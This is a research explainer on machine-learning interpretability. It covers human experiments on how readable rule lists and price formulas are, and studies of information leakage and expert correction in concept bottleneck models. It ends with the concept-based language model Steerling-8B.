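| Naming the concepts instead of writing them out | Named or not | 13.0 | 7.9 |
| One more repetition of the relevant terms | 2 to 5 times | 1.9 | 0.9 |

Going from one concept to five added about 24 seconds, while going from two rules to ten added 8 or 9 seconds. Repetition had no statistically significant effect. Length had a significant effect in only one version, the recipe version according to the paper's text but the clinical version according to its p-values.

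None of these changes significantly affected accuracy. The researchers had told participants to put accuracy first and speed second, so complexity probably slowed them down instead of making them less accurate. Participants also rated rule sets with more rules or more concepts as harder to use.

The comparison between concepts and rules isn't quite even. According to the longer report, *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, participants had to use every concept to reach the right answer but could skim past rules that didn't mention the alien's symptoms. The difference between concepts and rules therefore partly reflects how much participants could skip.

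In the experiment on length, people were also less accurate on counterfactual questions than on simulation questions. The drop was large enough to take someone from 95% correct to about 80%. Whether a model would have treated an applicant of another race differently is a counterfactual question, and people who can follow the model for one applicant may still get it wrong.

### The same rules with and without a name

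The rules below are an invented example in the style of the experiment. Both columns give the same recommendation for every alien.

| Concept written out | Concept named |
|---|---|
| | "Grey fever" means dizzy, or both hoarse and pale |
| If coughing, and either dizzy or both hoarse and pale: painkiller | If coughing with grey fever: painkiller |
| If sneezing, and either dizzy or both hoarse and pale: vitamin | If sneezing with grey fever: vitamin |
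| If itching: antibiotic | If itching: antibiotic |

Suppose an alien is coughing, hoarse and pale. In the left column, one line gives the answer. In the right column, the line about coughing mentions "grey fever", so the reader goes up to the definition, checks it against the symptoms and returns to the rule. Each step is easy, but the reader has to remember their place and what they were checking.

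A program that measured interpretability by counting symptoms would rate the right column as more interpretable, because it mentions eight symptoms and the left column mentions nine. If ten rules used the concept, the counts would be 24 for the right column and 41 for the left. Lage and colleagues had also expected names to help, and they suggest that the definitions may have made the rules harder to scan.

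Their expectation came from research on working memory, which holds a small amount of information while a person uses it. The psychologist George Miller argued in 1956 that it holds about seven items, but that one item can be a meaningful group. For example, the letters CIAFBINSA are easier to remember as CIA, FBI and NSA because people already know those abbreviations. But "grey fever" means nothing to a new reader, and participants saw a different alien in every question, so they had little chance to learn such terms.

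A named concept probably slows readers down until they know the name and speeds them up afterwards. Lage and colleagues cite a 2016 experiment by Schmid and colleagues in which intermediate concepts that people recognised sometimes helped them work through logic programs faster. A doctor, for example, doesn't have to look up "fever". The alien experiment shows that a step can have a clear meaning and still make the whole model slower to follow, but it doesn't show that named concepts are a bad idea in general. In Lipton's terms, the name may improve decomposability while making simulation harder.

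The results were consistent across the two stories, but the stories had the same logic, so this consistency is little evidence that the results hold for other kinds of models. *Human-in-the-Loop Interpretability Prior*, an earlier paper by Lage, reports that people's responses tended to favour different measures of simplicity on different data sets.

### Apartment prices with the formula shown or hidden

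Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, ran four experiments with 3,800 people in total, and registered their hypotheses in advance. Participants estimated what apartments on New York's Upper West Side had sold for, with help from a model. The simpler model used two inputs:

price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

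The first model prices an apartment with two bathrooms and 1,140 square feet at $1,580,000. A second model added six inputs, such as the maintenance fee and the distance to the subway. Some participants saw their model's formula, and others saw only its predictions. With one exception, the researchers chose apartments for which the two models gave the same rounded price, so the groups differed almost entirely in how the model looked.

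In the first two experiments, participants guessed what the model would predict, then saw its prediction and gave their own estimate of the price. The last two of the twelve apartments tested whether participants would follow the model when it was wrong. One had a single bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet. The model priced it at $1,516,000, of which $700,000 came from the second and third bathrooms.

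| Experiment | People | Was the visible two-input model easiest to predict? | Did people follow it more than the hidden eight-input model? | Did seeing a formula make people worse at correcting mistakes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. New York prices | 1,250 | Yes | No | Yes, on the three-bathroom apartment |
| 2. Prices divided by ten | 750 | Yes | No | Yes, on the three-bathroom apartment |
| 3. Own estimate before seeing the model | 1,000 | Not tested | No | No |
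| 4. Warning about odd apartments | 800 | Not tested | Not tested | Yes without the warning, no with it |

The benefit for prediction was large, and the harm was smaller. In the first experiment, the test statistics imply that people who saw the two-input formula guessed the model's output better than the other groups by about 0.9 standard deviations, a unit based on how much participants differed from one another. In the three experiments where the harm appeared, seeing a formula moved people's estimates for the oddest apartments towards the model's inflated price by about 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations, which was about $37,000 in the first experiment.

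Following the model more closely would have helped on ordinary apartments, because the model was more accurate than the participants. But people who saw the simple formula stayed no closer to its predictions than people who saw only the outputs of the eight-input model. In the third experiment, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues also measured how far people moved from their first estimate towards the model's. Someone who starts at $800,000, sees a prediction of $1.2 million and settles on $1 million has moved halfway. The two groups did not differ significantly on this measure either.

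People who saw the eight-input formula were the least accurate at predicting the model, worse even than people who saw no formula. The researchers found this pattern after the fact, but it appeared in both of the first two experiments. A linear formula with eight inputs seems simulatable by Lipton's definition, since anyone can work it out by hand in a few minutes, but most people in an online experiment will not do that. The coefficients may also distract them from the rough sense of prices they would otherwise pick up from examples.

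Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think distraction also explains the missed mistakes. In the fourth experiment, some participants saw a red message stating that an apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. With the message, seeing the formula no longer made participants significantly worse at noticing mistakes. This harm did not appear in the third experiment, possibly because participants had studied each apartment before they saw the model.

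The researchers themselves did find the formula's flaw by reading it. They designed the three-bathroom apartment after noticing how much a bathroom raised the model's predicted price. The designers of the doctors' pneumonia model also found its asthma error by reading the model. Both groups were examining their models, whereas the participants were trying to price an apartment. The participants were also members of the public using one kind of model, so experts or people using rule lists might do better.

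### Models built one simple change at a time

In *The Price of Interpretability*, Bertsimas, Jaillet and colleagues (2019) use "interpretable step" to mean a simple change that turns one model into a slightly more complex one, such as adding an input to a formula or a question to a decision tree. They call a sequence of such changes an interpretable path. They reason that people read models in this way, taking a formula term by term and a tree from the top down. The interpretable steps discussed so far were instead things a model computes on the way to its answer.

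Counting the changes gives familiar measures of simplicity, such as the number of inputs in a formula. Bertsimas and colleagues argue that the models along the way should also make sense, so they score a path by adding up its errors:

L = γc₁ + γ²c₂ + … + γᴷc_K

Here cₖ is the model's error after k changes, K is the number of changes, and a lower L is better. A large γ favours paths with few changes, and a small γ favours paths whose early models are accurate. A model's score is the lowest L of any path leading to it.

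In one example, a formula estimates a child's age from height and weight, which are closely correlated. The most accurate formula has a coefficient of 2.12 for height and −0.94 for weight. A formula that uses neither input has an error of 2.04.

| Path | Error after one change | Error after two changes | L when γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Height at 2.12, then weight at −0.94 | 1.13 | 0.25 | 1.38 |
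| Weight at −0.94, then height at 2.12 | 4.74 | 0.25 | 4.99 |
| Best possible first change, then best second | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.81 |

The first two paths end at the same formula, but the second path's first step predicts that heavier children are younger, which is worse than having no formula. The third path's first step makes more sense, but its final formula is less accurate. Bertsimas and colleagues call this kind of loss, here an extra error of 0.14, the price of interpretability: the accuracy given up for a model with a better score. Whether the loss is worthwhile depends on γ. When γ is 10, the first path scores 36.3 and the third 43.2, so the more accurate formula also has the better score.

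They also compare two small decision trees that tell two species of iris apart by their petals. Each tree has three questions and misclassifies two of 50 flowers. Only one separates the species fairly well after its first question, so it has the better score.

The two-test model from the start of the report shows how much depends on what counts as a simple change. Suppose a clinic has 100 patients, 25 with each combination of results, and the exactly-one rule is right for 24 of every 25. A tree that can ask about only one test at a time develops like this:

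| Tree so far | Patients misclassified |
|---|---|
| No questions | 50 |
| Ask about A | 50 |
| Also ask about B when A is negative | 27 |
| Also ask about B when A is positive | 4 |

With γ at 1, this path scores 50 + 27 + 4 = 81, and its first question appears useless. If the tree can include the question "do the tests agree?", that question alone leaves four patients misclassified, and the score is 4. Bertsimas and colleagues accept that the modeller chooses the steps. But to choose them, the modeller has to know which questions a reader finds simple, which is much of what a measure of interpretability is supposed to establish.

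The score comes from the model and the data, so it is what Doshi-Velez and Kim call a functionally-grounded evaluation. Some of its assumptions could fail when people use the models. For example, the score never gets worse when the last change is removed from a path, but Lage and colleagues cite a 2013 experiment by Kulesza and colleagues in which more complete explanations helped people understand how a recommendation system worked.

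### Exact details and gist

In *Psychological Foundations of Explainability and Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, a report for NIST, Broniatowski (2021) approaches interpretability through fuzzy-trace theory, a psychological theory of how people remember and use information. According to the theory, people form several mental versions of a message at once, including a verbatim version, which keeps the exact details, and a gist, which is the message's basic meaning to that person. People don't derive the gist from the verbatim version, and they prefer to decide using the simplest gist that still makes a useful distinction.

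Suppose a model estimates a 5% to 10% chance that a patient's sore throat is bacterial and recommends no antibiotics. A verbatim account lists every symptom, multiplies each by its coefficient and adds up the results. Broniatowski calls this an explanation, and a patient could check all of its arithmetic without learning whether to take antibiotics. Broniatowski uses "interpretation" for the gist, which is that antibiotics almost certainly won't help, may have unpleasant side effects and could harm other people by promoting resistance.

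On this view, a complete list of steps may convey no meaning, even if the model is simple. Broniatowski argues that rule lists and linear models assume a reader who already knows what the terms mean and why they matter. Readers can also take different gists from the same number. If a model chooses between two equally common categories and is right 26.7% of the time, a novice may conclude that it is useless, while an expert sees that reversing every answer would make it right 73.3% of the time.

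Fuzzy-trace theory fits the experiments reasonably well. Participants could apply the rules accurately even though the aliens meant nothing to them. People who saw the two-input price formula could predict its output, but they were slower to recognize that three bathrooms are too many for one bedroom. However, the price experiments did not test the theory, and distraction would explain their result just as well.

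One problem with using gist is that somebody has to choose it. Broniatowski describes a 5% to 10% chance as "virtually nil", but also notes that an experienced doctor might prescribe antibiotics anyway because it is better to be safe than sorry. Both are reasonable gists of the same number, but they lead to opposite decisions. A gist can also be clear and relevant while hiding a mistake. For a pneumonia patient with asthma, the gist of the faulty model's output would have been "low risk".

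Simulatability doesn't have this weakness, because it concerns the calculation the model performs, and a prediction of the model's output is either right or wrong. But the experiments show that it is a poor definition of interpretability on its own. People can simulate a model whose terms mean nothing to them, and they may still not notice when it fails. "Reasonable time" is also vague, since the eight-input formula is easy to use with a pencil but was worse than no formula for people who were estimating quickly.

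Wortman Vaughan and Wallach, who also worked on the price experiments, conclude in *A Human-Centered Agenda for Intelligible Machine Learning* that anyone who claims a system is intelligible should run experiments to check that its users can achieve their goals with it. The apartment model would need at least two tests, one of whether a buyer can predict the price it gives for three bathrooms and one of whether the buyer can tell that this price is absurd.

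## Bird and knee classifiers that predict named concepts first

The apartment formula is readable partly because its inputs, bathrooms and square feet, already have names. An image classifier's inputs are pixels, and a formula over pixels would mean little to anyone. One solution is to train a network to predict named properties from the pixels, then compute the answer from those properties alone. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) revived this older idea for modern neural networks, and the current debate about named intermediate steps starts from its results.

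In a concept bottleneck model, a function g maps the input x to a list of concept scores, and a function f maps those scores to the answer, so the prediction is f(g(x)). Koh and colleagues tested this design on two tasks. The first used CUB, a collection of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, with 112 yes-or-no concepts such as wing colour and beak shape. In the second, the model graded 36,369 knee X-rays for arthritis on a four-level scale. The ten concepts for this task, such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space, are ones that radiologists use for grading.

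Each X-ray had its own concept labels, but the bird labels were noisy, so the researchers took a majority vote within each species. If more than half of the crows in the data had black wings, they labelled every crow as having black wings.

They trained the two parts in three ways. In independent training, g learns to predict the true concepts and f learns to predict the answer from the true concepts. In sequential training, f learns from g's predicted scores instead. In joint training, g and f learn together by minimising the error in the answer plus λ times the error in the concepts, so a small λ allows larger errors in the concepts.

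| Model | Error in knee grade (scale of 0 to 3) | Birds misidentified |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5% |

Predicting named concepts first did not reduce accuracy on the knees, but it reduced accuracy on the birds by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points. It helped, however, when the background was misleading. Koh and colleagues gave each species its own kind of background in the training images, then switched the backgrounds for the test. The ordinary network misidentified 62.7% of the birds and the joint model 48.2%. The joint model probably did better because many species share a concept such as black wings, so the training images showed that concept against many backgrounds.

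### When an expert corrects a concept

The main attraction of these models is that a person can change a concept and see what happens to the answer. A radiologist who sees that a supposed bone spur is only a flaw in the image can set its score to "absent", and f recomputes the grade.

Koh and colleagues simulated this by replacing predicted concepts with their true values. On the X-rays, correcting two concepts reduced the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. These results are optimistic because the simulated expert never made mistakes, especially for the birds, where the "true" values were the majority votes.

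Independent training gave the best results when all ten concepts were corrected, which makes sense because f had learned from true values. But on the X-rays, a joint model with λ at 0.01 became slightly less accurate when given the true concepts, so its scores evidently represented something other than the concepts they were named after.

### How a beak score can identify a species

A concept score is usually a number between 0 and 1, which can carry much more information than a yes or a no. Suppose two species, P and Q, both have curved beaks, but photographs of P get a score of 0.81 for "curved beak" and photographs of Q get 0.84. A person would read both scores as a yes, but the last layer can learn to put a cut-off between them. For example, it could calculate the log odds that the bird is Q as 100 × (score − 0.825).

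| Bird | Score for "curved beak" | What a person reads | Log odds of Q | Probability of Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.81 | Yes | −1.5 | 18% |
| Q | 0.84 | Yes | 1.5 | 82% |
| P, after an expert confirms the curved beak | 1.00 | Yes | 17.5 | Almost 100% |

The concept's name cannot explain how the model distinguishes the two species. The last row is worse, because the expert confirms a concept the model had already predicted correctly, yet the answer changes from P to Q.

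Researchers call this leakage: a concept's value carries information beyond what the concept's name means. Kalampalikis, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models*, define it as the model's surplus accuracy over the best possible predictor that uses the true concepts:

Λ = max(accuracy of the model − best accuracy from true concepts, 0)

If the true concepts support an accuracy of at most 0.90 and the model reaches 0.94, then Λ is 0.04, and the extra accuracy must come from something other than the concepts. But a Λ of zero does not rule out leakage. A model could lose 0.06 by misreading concepts and regain 0.04 through leakage, which would put it at 0.88, below the 0.90 limit. Kalampalikis and colleagues exempt models with a deliberate side channel around the concepts, since these can legitimately exceed this limit.

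*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) examines individual concepts instead, using mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. It distinguishes scores that contain too much information about the answer from those that contain too much about other concepts. If P and Q are equally common and the beak scores always separate them, the score gives one bit of information about which of the two a bird is, while the true concept gives none.

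### Predicting odd numbers from fours and fives

In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) tested concept bottleneck models on the knee X-rays with only one concept at a time. If the bottleneck works, a model with one concept should do about as well as a predictor given that concept's true value. The joint model did far better, with errors between 0.44 and 0.50 depending on the concept, compared with 0.59 to 0.80 for the predictor given the true value.

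Independent and sequential models came much closer to the predictor with the true value, and Margeloiu and colleagues suggested that independent training may be the only method that works as intended. But their sequential model was also slightly better than that predictor for nine of the ten concepts, which suggests that joint training is not the only cause of leakage.

Margeloiu and colleagues also used saliency maps to check which parts of a photograph affected each bird concept. The maps for "leg colour" did not highlight the legs, and those for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird, even with independent training. They caution that saliency maps may not suit this purpose. The majority-vote labels might also explain the results. Every training photograph of a species has the same label for leg colour, even if the legs are hidden, so a network can get the concept right by recognising the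 species.

Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) give clearer evidence in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* that leakage does not need joint training. They trained a network to score handwritten digits for "is a 4" and "is a 5", using data that contained no 4s or 5s, so the true value of both concepts was always no. A second network then used only the two scores to predict whether each digit was odd or even. It should have been right 50% of the time, but was right 69% of the time.

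This happens because a score depends on how far an image is from the boundary between yes and no. One digit may look slightly more like a 4 than another does, and these small differences reflect where each image lies relative to the others. The second network can use this information to tell odd numbers from even ones, even though the first network wasn't trained to help with that task.

In another experiment, the correct answer was yes if at least two of three independent concepts were true, but the model had labels for only two of them. When those two disagree, the third determines the answer. The researchers measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random yes case above a random no case. The true values of the two labelled concepts allow an AUC of at most 0.875. The jointly trained model reached 0.999 because its scores for those two concepts also carried information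 about the third. Adding an unlabelled unit for the missing concept did not reliably help, because the unit often learned something else.

Rounding every score to 0 or 1 would remove the difference between 0.81 and 0.84. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* treats such rounded concepts as free of leakage by definition, provided the model learns them separately from the task. Mahinpei and colleagues disagree, because they found that even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts could together reveal a lot about an image. They also see leakage as a useful diagnostic, because if the exact scores predict the answer much better than the rounded ones, the list of concepts is probably missing something.

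### Whether there was ever a bottleneck

*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) argues that the problem lies in the training objective, which rewards each score for predicting its concept but doesn't penalise it for containing other information. In the worst case, a single score could encode the whole image and still satisfy the objective.

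Their remedy, the minimal concept bottleneck model, adds a penalty for any part of a component's value that the true concept can't predict. For a yes-or-no concept, the penalty pulls the value towards 3 when the concept is present and towards −3 when it is absent. In the example with two species, this would pull the beak values for P and Q together.

To measure leakage, Almudévar and colleagues left some properties out of the concept list. They then tested how much of the uncertainty about those properties the model's components removed, beyond what the true concepts already revealed. The table compares a standard concept bottleneck model with a minimal one under the strongest penalty. MPI3D and Shapes3D contain images of simple objects, CIFAR-10 contains small photographs in ten categories, and AwA2 contains photographs of animals.

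| Data | Leakage, standard | Leakage, minimal | Accuracy, standard | Accuracy, minimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D | 28.1% | 0.0% | 99.9% | 24.9% |
| Shapes3D | 18.1% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 30.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 18.5% | 17.6% | 73.8% | 70.5% |
| CUB | 3.8% | 2.4% | 77.6% | 73.5% |
| AwA2 | 1.4% | 0.7% | 91.1% | 88.7% |

On the two datasets of simple objects, the standard model's near-perfect accuracy came almost entirely from information outside its concepts. The penalty was much less effective on photographs, and it removed hardly any of the leakage on CIFAR-10.

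The measure can also miss leakage. With a weak penalty on Shapes3D, measured leakage fell to 2.5%, but the model still classified every object's shape correctly. The concepts alone allow only about 30% accuracy, so the components must still have contained information about shape. The measure missed this because it tracked the colours of the floor and walls.

Almudévar and colleagues argue that the lost accuracy is not a defect, because it shows the model relies less on information outside its concepts. They also found that correcting several concepts could make standard models less accurate but generally improved their minimal models.

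### The case for some leakage

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) starts from that loss of accuracy. Lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete, because labels are expensive and nobody can anticipate every concept a task will need. An animal classifier without the concept "scales", for example, will do poorly on reptiles. A model that can use only its listed concepts will therefore be inaccurate, and few people would use it.

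Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign if it meets two conditions. The first, sufficiency, is that the leaked information includes everything about the answer that is in the input but not in the concepts. The second, localisation, is that everything a concept contributes to the answer is in the part of the model that an expert changes when correcting that concept. To encourage both, training also penalises errors the model would still make if an expert had corrected every concept.

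The main experiment used only 22 concepts for the 200 bird species. One model also had a residual, a set of 500 unlabelled values that carries information the named concepts do not capture. It identified 73.3% of the birds correctly, compared with 47.6% for an independently trained model without a residual. The two models' concept scores were about equally accurate, and the model with the residual benefited more from corrections.

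Espinosa Zarlenga then compared how the two models used their concepts. For each species, an average of 4.31 of the five inputs with the largest weights in the last layer were the same in both models. Two independent models trained from different random starting points shared 4.45. Espinosa Zarlenga therefore asks why one model should count as interpretable and the other should not.

The five largest weights are weak evidence for this, because many small contributions can add up to more than a few large ones. For example, 500 contributions of 0.02 total 10, as much as five contributions of 2. The residual must matter a great deal, because it raises the accuracy by 26 percentage points. For at least a quarter of the birds, the model with the residual is right where the model without it is wrong, and the named concepts don't explain why.

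Espinosa Zarlenga replies that when the list of concepts is incomplete, a model without leakage can't fully explain its predictions either. This seems to confuse explaining why a bird belongs to a species with explaining why the model gave its answer. Twenty-two concepts may be too few to determine the species, but they can fully determine what a model without leakage will answer, including its mistakes. A user of the model with the residual gets better answers but only part of the reasons for them, which may well be a good tradeoff.

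### Corrections that make the answer worse

In *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models* (2026), Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, including Espinosa Zarlenga, later showed that the two conditions are not enough. They proved that a model can satisfy localisation exactly, and sufficiency as closely as desired, even though correcting a concept makes its predictions arbitrarily worse.

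For example, a hypothetical model might distinguish a red-winged species from a brown-winged one but misread the colour in certain lighting. Its residual contains a signal that is on in that lighting, and the last layer has learned to reverse the predicted colour whenever the signal is on.

| True wings | Wings according to the model | Misreading signal | Answer before correction | Answer after correction |
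|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | Red | Off | Red-winged | Red-winged |
| Red | Brown | On | Red-winged | Brown-winged (wrong) |
| Brown | Brown | Off | Brown-winged | Brown-winged |
| Brown | Red | On | Brown-winged | Red-winged (wrong) |

The model always predicts the right species unless an expert corrects the colour. The correction leaves the signal on, so the last layer reverses the corrected colour and predicts the wrong species. If the two species are equally common and the lighting affects both equally often, this model meets both of Espinosa Zarlenga's conditions exactly.

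Training on fully corrected concepts would discourage this trick, but real experts usually correct only a few concepts. Verghese and colleagues tested partial correction, using 80 different sets of 50 bird concepts and 512 random orders of correction. With Espinosa Zarlenga's penalty, the models did slightly better on average once every concept was correct. But in 91.2% of the orders, the average error was at some point higher than before any correction.

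They then added a second penalty, which applies whenever correcting one more concept increases the error. This reduced the share of correction orders in which the error increased at any point, even slightly, to 51.4%. It also cut the average size of the worst increase by 92.6%, and bird identification stayed at about 78% throughout. Still, a radiologist who corrects two concepts out of fifty needs to know that those corrections will help, and neither penalty guarantees this.

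### Roman law as a description of photographs

Many newer models avoid the cost of human labels by using a vision-language model, which scores how well an image matches a piece of text. *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues, 2026) found that some of these models hardly need meaningful concepts. On a hundred categories of ImageNet photographs, models were more than 85% accurate even when their concepts were terms from Roman law or random strings of letters.

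This happens because, if one linear layer computes the concepts and another computes the answer, the two amount to a single linear layer, and the last layer can undo whatever the concept layer did. Suppose a network summarises an image in two numbers, u and v, and the concept scores are u + v and u − v. Half the sum of the scores is u and half their difference is v, so the last layer can recover both numbers, whatever the scores are called.

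Tapli and colleagues propose three remedies:

- **Check the concepts before training.** For each image, they turn the scores of the 100 best-matching concepts into shares that add up to 1, then compute the entropy, which is low when a few concepts stand out and reaches its maximum of 4.61 when all match equally. Relevant concepts scored 3.66 on the ImageNet photographs, Roman law 4.50 and random strings 4.57. On the birds the gap was much smaller, with 4.31 for relevant concepts and 4.49 for Roman law.
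- **Put a non-linear step in the concept layer**, so that the two layers no longer collapse into one. Random strings then cost about 25 percentage points of accuracy.
- **Train the model to imitate an opaque classifier as well as the correct labels.** This raised accuracy from 82.3% to 85.5%, compared with 91.3% for the opaque classifier itself.

The non-linear step makes the choice of concepts matter, but it doesn't stop leakage. With meaningless concepts, a model's accuracy drops 25 points from about 85%, but it still picks the right category out of a hundred about 60% of the time. Tapli and colleagues say that researchers need to check the models trained by imitation for leakage.

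### When a concept deserves its name

Accuracy on labelled examples is not enough to justify a concept's name, since a beak score can be correct for every beak and still identify the species. Marconato, Passerini and Teso propose a stricter test in *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2023), based on whether a person could transfer the name from their own concept to the model's.

In one thought experiment, a person has a set of knobs that each change one property of the world, such as an object's colour or shape, and a display of the model's values. If the person turns the colour knob and one value changes in a way they can follow, they can call that value "colour". The model's concepts count as aligned with the person's if this works for each concept.

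Alignment requires, first, that each of the model's concepts depend on only one of the person's concepts, so that it stays the same when anything else changes. The beak score fails because it moves from 0.81 to 0.84 when the species changes and the beak does not. Second, the value must on average move in one direction as the property increases. A score that went from 0.1 to 0.9 and back to 0.5 as beaks became more curved would fail, even if only the beak affected it, because a person could not tell what 0.5 meant.

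Marconato and colleagues prove that aligned concepts cannot leak. They too hold that the audience matters, because a doctor may have the concept "intraepithelial" but a patient usually doesn't.

The test is hard to run on photographs because nobody can change the shape of a crow's beak and leave the rest of the bird unchanged, so researchers would need synthetic or edited images. Even then, the test covers only half of what a user needs to know. It shows whether the predicted concept changes when the actual feature does. The user also needs to know whether the final prediction responds to the concept, which can be checked by having an expert correct the concept.

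A model can do well on one of these and badly on the other. A perfectly aligned beak score may have no effect on the answer, like the step multiplied by zero in the two-test model. Conversely, Espinosa Zarlenga trained a network so that its answers improved when someone set certain units to the true concept values, without training those units to predict the concepts. The units' own values matched the concepts only loosely, with an average AUC of 0.81.

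### Asking one question at a time

Even with perfect concepts, it is hard to follow how the model combines them when it has 112 weights for each of 200 species. *Interpretable by Design* (Chattopadhyay, Slocum and colleagues, 2022) avoids this with a model that works through a series of yes-or-no questions defined by the user, such as "Does the bird have a yellow belly?" The prediction depends only on the questions and answers, so they are the whole explanation.

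At each step, the method picks the question with the highest expected information gain, given the answers so far. If eight species are equally likely, it would choose a question that splits them four and four, which gives 1 bit of information, over one that separates a single species from the other seven, which gives 0.54 bits on average. It stops when it has enough evidence for a prediction. In the paper's example, seven questions identify a bird.

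Yes-or-no answers cannot record the difference between scores of 0.81 and 0.84. But if a trained classifier supplies the answers, it can still output yes for "yellow belly" based on the bird's species rather than the colour of its belly. The chain of questions can also be long. It averaged about 199 questions when Chattopadhyay and colleagues used the method to sort HuffPost news items by topic.

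## Steerling-8B, a language model built from labelled concepts

A bird classifier can work with 112 concepts, but a model that writes about any subject needs far more than people could label by hand. In February 2026 the company Guide Labs released Steerling-8B, a language model with eight billion parameters and more than 130,000 concepts. Guide Labs calls it the first inherently interpretable language model in its launch post, *Steerling-8B* (2026). Barbiero and colleagues, whose 2025 definition compares a model's answers with a user's, have since devised formal tests for such models and tried one on Steerling.

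### A hidden state in three parts

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each position it computes a hidden state, a list of numbers that summarises the token and its context. The last layer turns the hidden state into a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. Tokens with higher logits are more likely to appear in the output. Most language models predict tokens one at a time. Steerling fills in masked tokens in blocks of 64, but its last layer works the same way.

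According to Guide Labs' *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, the technical report, Steerling splits the hidden state h into three parts just before the last layer:

h = k + u + ε

The first part, k, comes from 33,732 known concepts, which Guide Labs labelled in advance. Each concept has an embedding, a list of numbers that represents it, and k is the sum of these embeddings, each multiplied by its concept's activation, a number between 0 and 1. The second part, u, is the same kind of sum for about 101,000 discovered concepts, which develop during training without labels. The last part, the residual ε, is whatever remains.

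The last layer only multiplies and adds, so anyone can calculate exactly how much each part contributes to a logit. In this invented example, the hidden state has two numbers, and the weights for the token "stock" are 1.5 and 1.

| Part | Value | Contribution to the logit of "stock" |
|---|---|---|
| Known concept "investing" (activation 0.9, embedding (2, 0)) | (1.8, 0) | 2.7 |
| Discovered concept (activation 0.5, embedding (0, 1)) | (0, 0.5) | 0.5 |
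| Residual | (0.2, 0.5) | 0.8 |
| Hidden state | (2.0, 1.0) | 4.0 |

The concepts contribute 3.2 of the logit's 4.0, or 80%. But the concept contributions and the residual would add up to exactly 4.0 for any set of concepts. If the embedding for "investing" were a random pair of numbers, the residual would make up the difference. The residual can also cancel the effect of an intervention. Setting the activation of "investing" to 0 lowers the logit to 1.3 only if the residual keeps its old value. If the program recalculates the residual, the logit is still 4.0.

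The split between known concepts, discovered concepts and the residual is meaningful only because of how Guide Labs trained the model. Guide Labs randomly blanked part of the residual (10% at first and 30% later) so that the model couldn't rely on it too heavily. Penalties pushed the known concepts to match their labels, the discovered concepts to reproduce what the known ones left out, and the two groups not to duplicate each other. In the last stage, Guide Labs allowed only 32 known and 128 discovered concepts at each position.

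In the launch post, Guide Labs reports that concepts account for over 84% of the contributions to Steerling's logits on new text. The figure combines known and discovered concepts, so it doesn't show how much comes from concepts that had names before training. Guide Labs names discovered concepts after training, based on the tokens they favour most. Examples in Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) include British spellings, the word "you" in six languages, and broken text encoding. On a coherence measure that Guide Labs calculated from the embeddings, discovered concepts mostly scored 0.20 to 0.30 and known ones 0.35 to 0.45.

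Only the final step is readable in this way. Ordinary neural network layers still compute the activations, and Guide Labs does not claim that people can understand those layers.

### How Guide Labs made the labels

Guide Labs found no existing list of concepts that was broad enough, so it built one. It cut 6.6 million documents into 44 million short passages and had a language model from Mistral tag them, which produced about 14 million different tags. A clustering program sorted the tags into 80,000 groups. The language model rated each group's coherence, and Guide Labs discarded about 17,000 groups. The model then named the rest, and Guide Labs merged near-duplicates. Guide Labs then added about 126 labels for things like tone and trained a smaller model to apply the whole list to 1.5 trillion tokens of text.

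A language model can give a fluent name to a meaningless group of tags, so Guide Labs also had people assess the concepts. For each of 100 concepts, annotators saw only the words that were unusually common in passages with that label. They judged that the words formed a recognisable concept in 55% of responses, a borderline one in 27% and none in 17%. For 34 of the concepts, annotators then rated how well names fitted the words. The machine-written names averaged 3.98 out of 5 and names written by other annotators 3.50, while names taken from similar concepts averaged 2.72 or less.

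This is good evidence for the names, though it covers only 34 of the 33,732 concepts. The study did not test whether the labels on particular passages were right. Guide Labs used a language model to rate the relevance of labels on new passages, and the average was 2.94 out of 5, where 2 means that the concept is at least minimally present.

The labels also apply to whole passages and do not show which words express the concept. During training, the program therefore combines a concept's activations kₜ at every token t into the probability that the concept appears somewhere in the passage:

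p = 1 − (1 − k₁)(1 − k₂)…(1 − kₙ)

In a passage of three tokens, activations of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8 give a probability of 0.84. But an activation of only 0.02 at each of 150 tokens gives 0.95. A concept can therefore match its label on a passage without being clearly active at any token in it. Late in training, Guide Labs added about 400 million tokens of text with token-level labels.

### What the makers report about capability and scale

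Guide Labs trained Steerling on 1.35 trillion tokens. It reports that the model's average benchmark score is within about 10% of the scores of similarly sized open models that used roughly 2 to 16 times as much computation.

Guide Labs trained smaller models with and without the concepts, using a wide range of computing power, to test how the concepts affect error as models grow. The concepts increased error by a small amount that did not grow with scale. One reason is that the list of concepts stays the same length while the rest of the model grows, so the concept layer makes up about 89% of a model with ten million parameters but only 4% of Steerling. Trends from the small models predicted an error of 2.61 for Steerling on Guide Labs' measure, and the actual error was 2.72.

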